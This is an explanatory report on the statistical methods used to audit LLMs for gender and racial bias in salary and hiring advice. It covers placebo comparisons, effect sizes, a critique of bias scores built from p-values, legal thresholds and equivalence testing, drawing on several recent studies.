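In a placebo comparison, the auditor looks for a gap where there should be none, for example between two sets of women's names. If the placebo gap is as large as the gap between men and women, the auditor has no good evidence of gender bias.

The simplest placebo test splits the women's names at random into two halves, compares their average salaries, and repeats this 1,000 times. With 40 women's names, ten repeats per name, and the name and run variation assumed in earlier sections, the standard error of a placebo gap is 1.02%, so about 95% of the placebo gaps should fall within 2% of zero. The gap between 40 women's and 40 men's names has a smaller standard error, 0.72%, because each group has twice as many names. If the auditor's software reports a standard error of 0.2% for that gap, the analysis is probably counting repeats as separate names.

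The auditor can test whether rarity explains the gap by comparing common women's names with rare ones. A random split can't test this because it checks only the estimate of the noise. Suppose the rare names get salaries 1.8% lower, and 70% of the women's names are rare but only 30% of the men's. If rarity lowers men's salaries by the same percentage, it accounts for about 0.7 percentage points (0.4 × 1.8) of a 2% gender gap. The same method works for names that suggest different ages or social classes.

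The placebo comparison needs the same structure as the real one. *AgentFairBench* warns that noise can look like bias if an auditor compares the range across several groups with the difference between two. An audit that reports the range across eight groups of names therefore needs eight placebo groups.

Another kind of placebo rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. When they compared those effects with the effects of paraphrases that changed about as many tokens, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

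This is a good reason to distrust an audit that only counts how often the answer changes. But similar rates of change do not rule out bias, because the count doesn't record the direction of the changes. For a yes-or-no decision, *Instability Floors* (2026) shows that a true effect raises the rate of change by only the square of its size. If a model already changes 10% of its answers between identical runs, a bias of 5 percentage points raises that rate to 10.25%. An average gap is much more sensitive to bias because random changes in opposite directions cancel. When Yang and colleagues measured direction in a task where models predict people's occupations from biographies, they found clear gender bias.

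An audit also needs to show that it could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to part of their data. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but it could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. None of their 36 comparisons between real groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the audit could have missed real gaps of about 0.10.

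### Rerunning the audit on the current model

The direction of a gap can reverse between model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured male candidates by 1.92 percentage points, while the models tested from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The racial bias first favoured White candidates, then Black candidates, and then moved towards neutrality. So we can't use the GPT-3.5 results of Nghiem and colleagues to predict even which group a current model would favour.

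A model's settings can affect the results as much as its version. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on decisions about pain treatment. The share of responses that gave the same White male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, although the serving software and prompt format also differed between some configurations. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for the false discovery rate. In a small test with two models, Vohra and Ravikiran found that turning on reasoning reduced the rating advantage of Black applicants from 0.075 points to 0.009. The auditor should therefore use the same version and reasoning setting as the people affected.

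A rerun is usually cheap. In the ChatGPT audit, the 98,800 prompts for each version cost about $27 on average. The auditor can also reuse the same names and prompts to test directly whether the gap has changed.

Even a fresh audit is a weak basis for ranking models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* applied ten bias tests to ten models. The tests could detect bias, but they gave different results for which model was most biased. For bias related to social class, agreement between the tests was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance.

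### When people meet only one wording

Someone who receives a low offer isn't helped by the fact that another wording would have produced a fair one. If a company's hiring software sends the same prompt for every candidate, a gap in that prompt affects all of them. The company should test that exact prompt and should not dismiss the gap because it disappears in four other wordings that nobody uses.

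If a model offers a woman named Lakisha a lower salary because it associates her name with poverty, she loses the same amount as if it had responded to her race. Someone who writes to OLMo2 in African American Vernacular English may likewise get lower salary advice whether or not the model infers the user's race. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the user's race would not help if the model responds to the dialect.

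Averaging over wordings can also hide harm. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the language of a job advert changed the direction of racial bias in hiring simulations. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the advert used inclusive language, and some disadvantaged them when it used phrases about cultural fit. The average gap over both kinds of advert could be close to zero even if a model treats candidates unequally with each kind. An auditor should therefore report the gap for each wording as well as the average.

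Unlike hiring software, a chatbot receives questions phrased in many ways. A gap that appears with one invented wording may affect almost nobody, so the auditor should use wordings from real conversations where possible. If only one of 20 wordings shows a gap, the auditor can run new queries with that wording to check whether the gap was a false alarm. If the gap persists, the audit supports a claim about that prompt on that version of the model, and a company that uses the prompt has reason to change it.

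## Judging whether a certain gap is large enough to matter

With enough queries, an audit can detect a salary gap too small to notice on a payslip. If an auditor collects 10,000 independent answers for each gender, and the answers have a standard deviation of 8% of salary, a gap of 0.22% is statistically significant. On a salary of $75,000, that gap is only $166 a year.

Born and colleagues ran an audit of this size on current models. They first ran an exploratory study of 6,000 queries, which produced the $2,408 gap discussed earlier and a list of things candidates might negotiate. They used that list to build a menu of 25 employment terms for their preregistered study of four models and 80,000 queries. In that study, the gap in favour of men ranged from $1,594 on Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

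The models also ranked flexibility, caregiving and well-being as higher priorities for women, and financial rewards, mobility and advancement as higher priorities for men. Their advice closely followed separate ratings from an online sample of Americans, who had judged which terms go with being a primary caregiver or a breadwinner. So the salary gap measures only part of the difference in the advice. A woman who followed it might ask for almost the same salary as a man but put less effort into getting equity or a promotion.

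### From dollars to percentages

Born and colleagues show the average salaries only in a chart, so we have to assume an average to express the gaps as percentages. If it is $75,000, the smallest gap, on Llama, is 2.1% and the largest, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, is 21%. If it is $150,000, they are 1.1% and 10.6%. The Claude gap is large at any ordinary professional salary, but an auditor who regards 2% as the smallest gap that matters can't tell whether the Llama gap matters without knowing the average.

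The main text also doesn't give the number of names. Born and colleagues took the names from earlier audits and checked the results name by name. To see how much the number matters, suppose average recommendations differ between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of $2,000. With ten names per gender, the choice of names alone gives the gap a standard error of $894, so Llama's gap would be 1.8 standard errors from zero. With 40 names per gender, it would be 3.6. Claude's gap would be about 18 standard errors from zero with ten names per gender, and still 3.6 if the standard deviation were five times as large. A short list of names could cast doubt on Llama's gap, the smallest, but would cast little doubt on Claude's, the largest.

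### What an effect size depends on

Researchers often divide a gap by the standard deviation of the answers to get an effect size called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Born and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommendations are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man is higher than one for a woman about 54% of the time when the effect size is 0.14, and about 65% when it is 0.56.

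An effect size measures a gap in standard deviations, so it can change even when the dollar gap doesn't. Claude's gap is ten times Llama's in dollars, but the largest effect size is only four times the smallest. The standard deviation of Claude's recommendations must therefore be at least two and a half times that of Llama's, which makes Claude's gap look smaller as an effect size.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares the amounts in euros that models give to founders with different names and backgrounds. Between two versions of Mistral Large, the standard deviation of these amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000, so the effect size of an elite background rose even though the gap in euros did not. For example, a constant gap of €20,000 would have risen from 0.19 to 0.51 standard deviations.

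The opposite happened when the same audit tested Claude Fable 5.1 twice, five weeks apart. The effect size rose by about a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.88, but the answers also became more variable. Multiplying each effect size by that test's overall standard deviation suggests that the gap in euros roughly doubled, from about €39,000 to €77,000.

When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a small gap produces a very large effect size. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), an audit of personality ratings, Claude, answering in Korean, rated women 0.41 points higher than men for emotionality on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect size was 2.04, far above the usual threshold for "large", because the ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The effect size also depends on the formula. For fearfulness, one component of emotionality, two formulas gave 1.44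 and 0.81 for the same gap of half a point.

In a salary audit, the standard deviation also depends on which jobs the auditor includes. A $2,000 gap among accountants whose recommended salaries have a standard deviation of $8,000 has an effect size of 0.25. If adding surgeons and cashiers raises the standard deviation to $40,000, the same $2,000 gap has an effect size of 0.05. The percentage gap is easier to interpret and should be the main result. Effect sizes are still useful for planning how many queries to run and for comparing outcomes that have no natural unit.

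### A bias score made from p-values

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo define bias as one minus the p-value, combined over all pairs of genders. They expected an unbiased model to give nearly identical distributions of answers, with a p-value of 1 and a bias score of 0.

An unbiased model doesn't behave that way. If there is no true difference, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bias score for two genders averages 0.5 and often comes out much higher. (As printed, the formula also counts every pair twice, which would double the score. This is presumably a slip.)

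The score also rises with the number of queries. The table assumes an observed gap of exactly 1%, independent answers and a standard deviation of 8%.

| Answers per gender | Gap | Effect size | p-value | One minus the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
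| 5,000 | 1% | 0.125 | below 0.000001 | above 0.999999 |

The model is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the last column would think its bias had doubled between the first row and the fourth. A 4% gap in an audit with ten answers per gender would score only about 0.7, which is lower than the score for a 0.1% gap with 200,000 answers per gender.

Gerszberg and colleagues gave each model 120 résumés with 25 names per gender, which makes 3,000 answers per gender to each question. If a test treats those answers as independent, a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations is statistically significant, so many bias scores end up close to 1. With gender-neutral names followed by pronouns, the p-values for pay were about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Llama 2 7B and 0.015 for Mistral 7B, which gives bias scores of 1.00 and 0.98. Yet Mistral had the widest pay gaps of any model within single industries.

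The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used for pay compares whole distributions, so a model that gave men and women the same average salary but gave women a narrower range would also get a high bias score. The difference in range may be worth knowing about, but it isn't a gap in average pay.

They then used the score to judge two changes to the prompt, one asking the model for its reasons and the other telling it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither lowered the score consistently. But if a model has no bias with or without the change, the score will fall about half the time by chance. If it has a clear bias in both cases, both scores will be close to 1 even if the change halved the gap. Comparing the gaps themselves, with a confidence interval for the change, would avoid both problems.

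### Where the 89 cents came from

That paper's pay results cover models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0. All the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended less pay for women on average. The most quoted figure, 89 cents for women per dollar for men, comes from Mistral 7B in consulting, when pronouns were the gender cue and the prompt included the diversity instruction. It was the widest of about 1,250 gaps, one for each combination of model, prompt, type of cue and industry. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

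The paper also measures the gap by the share of recommended salaries that are above the average. For Llama 2 7B, that share differs by almost 16 percentage points between men and non-binary candidates. This number isn't comparable to the 3 cents, although it sounds much larger. If 58% of men's salaries and 42% of non-binary candidates' salaries are above the average, and salaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8%, the pay gap is about 3.2%.

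### Invented workers with equal pay

A much larger data set shows almost no gender gap in pay. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations. Each prompt named only the occupation, and the model made up the worker's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography.

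In official US statistics, the median gap across the occupations that could be compared was $7,592 in favour of men. In the models' output, the median gap was $0 for three models and $750 for Gemini, although a chart caption gives $0 for all four. Male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three of the four models gave men and women the same salary. The paper concludes that the models treat salary mostly as a property of the occupation.

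This is compatible with the gaps in salary advice. A model can fill in an electrician's profile with a typical salary for electricians. Negotiation advice requires it to estimate how much a particular user should ask for, which leaves more room for assumptions about that person's confidence, family or attitude to risk. Salary is also one of seven fields in the profile, while in an audit it is often the whole answer.

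The researchers' summary statistics could also hide small gaps. The median gap across occupations could be $0 even if men earned more in some occupations and women earned more in others. If the researchers also used medians to compare salaries within each occupation, round salary figures could hide a gap of one or two percent, as happened in Geiger and colleagues' ChatGPT audit.

Some comparisons also rest on few people of one gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 made 99% of them the same gender. Pay could be compared in only 11 to 24 occupations per model. If 99% of 10,000 electricians are men, the women's figure comes from 100 profiles. This design also doesn't ensure that the invented men and women have the same age or experience.

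The persona audit is good evidence that these models don't copy the real pay gap when they invent workers, but it doesn't show that the same models give unbiased salary advice.

### Dollars over a career

People often make a small salary gap vivid by adding it up over a working life. According to MIT Sloan (2026), MBA graduates who didn't negotiate started on $6,450 less on average, which could add up to about $779,000 over 40 years with 5% annual raises. By the same arithmetic, the gaps Born and colleagues found would add up to about $193,000 for Llama 3.3 and $1.9 million for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

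Those totals are correct but easy to misread, because about two thirds of the $779,000 comes from the assumed raises. Discounting future pay at 5% a year gives a present value of $258,000, which is 40 times $6,450. The gap does not grow in percentage terms, since someone who starts 2% lower and gets the same percentage raises earns 2% less every year and over the whole career.

The calculation also assumes that a lower target reduces pay by the same amount and that the difference persists through every job change. Born and colleagues measured the advice, not what people did with it, although they cite decades of research showing that expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome. If half the difference in targets carried over to pay, Llama's gap would cost a woman about $800 in the first year.

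### Comparing the gap with real pay gaps

Gerszberg and colleagues compare their results with the overall US pay gap. In March 2024, women working full time earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned. The models' gap of under 3 cents looks small next to that.

But the 84 cents compares women and men who do different jobs and have different amounts of experience, while a salary audit compares identical candidates. The fair comparison is with real pay differences between equally qualified people in the same job, which are probably much smaller than 16%. Even an exact match with the real gap wouldn't show that the model is fair. Van der Linden and colleagues make this point about their own official benchmarks, which they treat as a description of the labour market, not a target.

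### Comparing the gap with irrelevant details

Another way to judge a gap is to compare it with the effect of something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which applicants are listed. When Vohra and Ravikiran had five models rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical attention, being listed first gave an applicant an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't reliably show that order matters more, but it seems to matter at least as much.

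A company can use this comparison to decide what to fix first, but the smaller effect can still do harm. A gap between men and women hurts the same people every time. If the software lists applicants in random order, however, each of them will sometimes benefit and sometimes lose, and over many applications the effect of order mostly evens out. Prompt wording can also move everybody's recommended salary by thousands of dollars without favouring either gender.

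### Thresholds in employment law

The law contains several numerical thresholds, and auditors are tempted to borrow them. Lawmakers and courts designed each one for a different purpose.

The European Union's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive uses a 5% threshold for employers that have to report their pay. An employer must review its pay together with workers' representatives if the average pay of men and women in the same category of workers differs by at least 5%, and the employer can't justify the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria and doesn't correct it within six months. A gap of 4% isn't automatically lawful. The threshold applies to what employers actually pay, and the directive doesn't set a tolerance for salary advice.

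The American four-fifths rule comes from hiring guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. A test that 60% of men and 45% of women pass would fall short, because 45 is 75% of 60. The rule applies to selection rates, and if it were used for salaries, paying women 81 cents for every dollar paid to men would be acceptable. An executive order in April 2025 made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, though it could not change the underlying statute.

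The two-standard-deviation rule comes from 1977 US Supreme Court decisions on jury selection and teacher hiring. The court reasoned that chance is a doubtful explanation when the number of people selected differs from the expected number by more than two or three standard deviations. These "standard deviations" are standard errors in this report's terms, so the rule is a significance test and has the same weakness as any p-value.

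New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Gerszberg and colleagues cite it as a reason for research like theirs. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no maximum gap.

An auditor can mention these thresholds for context after checking the rules currently in force, but none of them determines whether a 2% gap in a chatbot's advice is acceptable.

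### Whether every real gap is bias

Born and colleagues take the strict view that identical people should get identical advice. The users in their prompts gave no information about their families or preferences, so any difference in the advice came from assumptions about gender. Born and colleagues call this discrimination, and would do so even if women did care more about flexibility on average, because the average may be wrong for the woman who is asking. They also point out that users can't detect the problem, because a female candidate never sees the advice that an otherwise identical man received, whereas an employer can compare what it pays men and women.

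The case for ignoring tiny gaps is that counting them as bias makes the label less useful. Changing a name or pronoun changes the calculation behind every answer, which usually moves the average salary, even if only by a few dollars. With enough queries, an auditor could therefore find a statistically significant gap in most models. If all of them count as biased, the label doesn't help a company choose between a model that recommends $50 less to women and one that recommends $15,000 less.

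Identical advice can also have unequal results. MIT Sloan describes an experiment with 1,133 HR professionals in which the same salary request made a lower-class candidate seem less cooperative than a higher-class one and led to worse hiring evaluations. If employers punish some people more for asking, a cautious adviser might suggest a lower figure to protect them. But the adviser would then have to explain the risk, because a user who sees only the lower figure can't decide whether to take that risk.

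If a model recommends salaries 0.3% lower for women and the gap isn't due to chance, the model treats women and men unequally, but the gap may still be too small to matter. Whether it is large enough to act on depends partly on how hard it is to remove. A company whose hiring software sends names to a model can usually delete them first, so it has little reason to tolerate even a small gap. A chatbot's developer can't hide what users tell the model about themselves, and may reasonably work on the larger gaps first.

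### Testing for the absence of a meaningful gap

An audit that finds no significant gap hasn't shown that the gap is small. To show that, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule this out.

The auditor sets a limit, for example 2% in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true gap is below +2%, and the other whether it is above −2%. If both are significant at the 5% threshold, the auditor can conclude that the gap is smaller than 2%. The auditor can get the same answer more quickly by checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, lies entirely between −2% and +2%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

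An audit with 160 names per group and four repeats per name has a standard error of 0.5%, given the name and run variation assumed throughout. If it finds a gap of 0.6%, the 90% interval runs from −0.2% to 1.4%, and the audit passes. The gap is 2.8 standard errors below the upper limit of 2%, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

Now suppose an audit with 40 names and two repeats finds the same gap of 0.6%. Its standard error is 1.34%, so the interval runs from −1.6% to 2.8%. The gap isn't significantly different from zero, but the true gap could be larger than 2%, so the auditors should report the result as inconclusive. This audit could never have passed, because its interval extends 2.2% on each side and even an observed gap of zero would have left gaps above 2% possible.

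The ordinary test and the equivalence test answer different questions, so every combination of results can occur:

| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Smaller than 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.2% to 1.4% | No | Yes |
| 0.6% | 1.34% | −1.6% to 2.8% | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% to 1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% to 3.3% | Yes | Inconclusive |
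| 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.2% to 4.8% | Yes | No |

The third row describes a gap that is real but below the limit, which very large audits will often find.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, excludes zero, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It also passed an equivalence test with a limit of 0.090 points. For rankings, an equivalence test with a limit of 0.067 positions was inconclusive with 150 sets of applicants (p = 0.33). They then added 600 sets, and the p-value fell to 0.013. They disclose that they decided to add data after seeing the first estimate, which makes this result weaker than one from a sample size fixed in advance.

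### Choosing the limit and the sample size

A generous limit makes the test easy to pass. With a 5% limit, a 2% gap in the small audit with 40 names would still count as no meaningful difference, because the interval would end at 4.2%. The auditor therefore has to choose the limit before seeing the results and justify it in dollars. A 2% limit on a $75,000 salary means treating a loss of up to $1,500 a year as unimportant, and some of the people affected would disagree.

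Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from the gaps an earlier study reported. This is a sensible way to test whether that study's findings carry over to hiring. But passing such a test shows only that the gap is smaller than the earlier one, which may have been large enough to matter.

An equivalence test also needs its own sample size calculation. With a 2% limit and four repeats per name, an audit needs 86 names per group to have an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. This gives a standard error of about 0.68%. If the true gap is 1%, the audit needs 248 names per group for the same chance, because the estimate will usually be closer to the limit.

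The conclusion covers only the gap that the auditor tested. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), an audit in which models recommended salaries for people in edited photographs, warns that gaps can change direction between occupations, so a small pooled gap doesn't rule out large ones in single occupations. To claim that there is no meaningful gap in any of 28 occupations, the auditor has to pass an equivalence test in each one. These tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the claim already requires all of them to pass. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and they are independent, the chance of passing all 28 is only 0.2%. Raising that chance to 80% takes a little over twice as many names.
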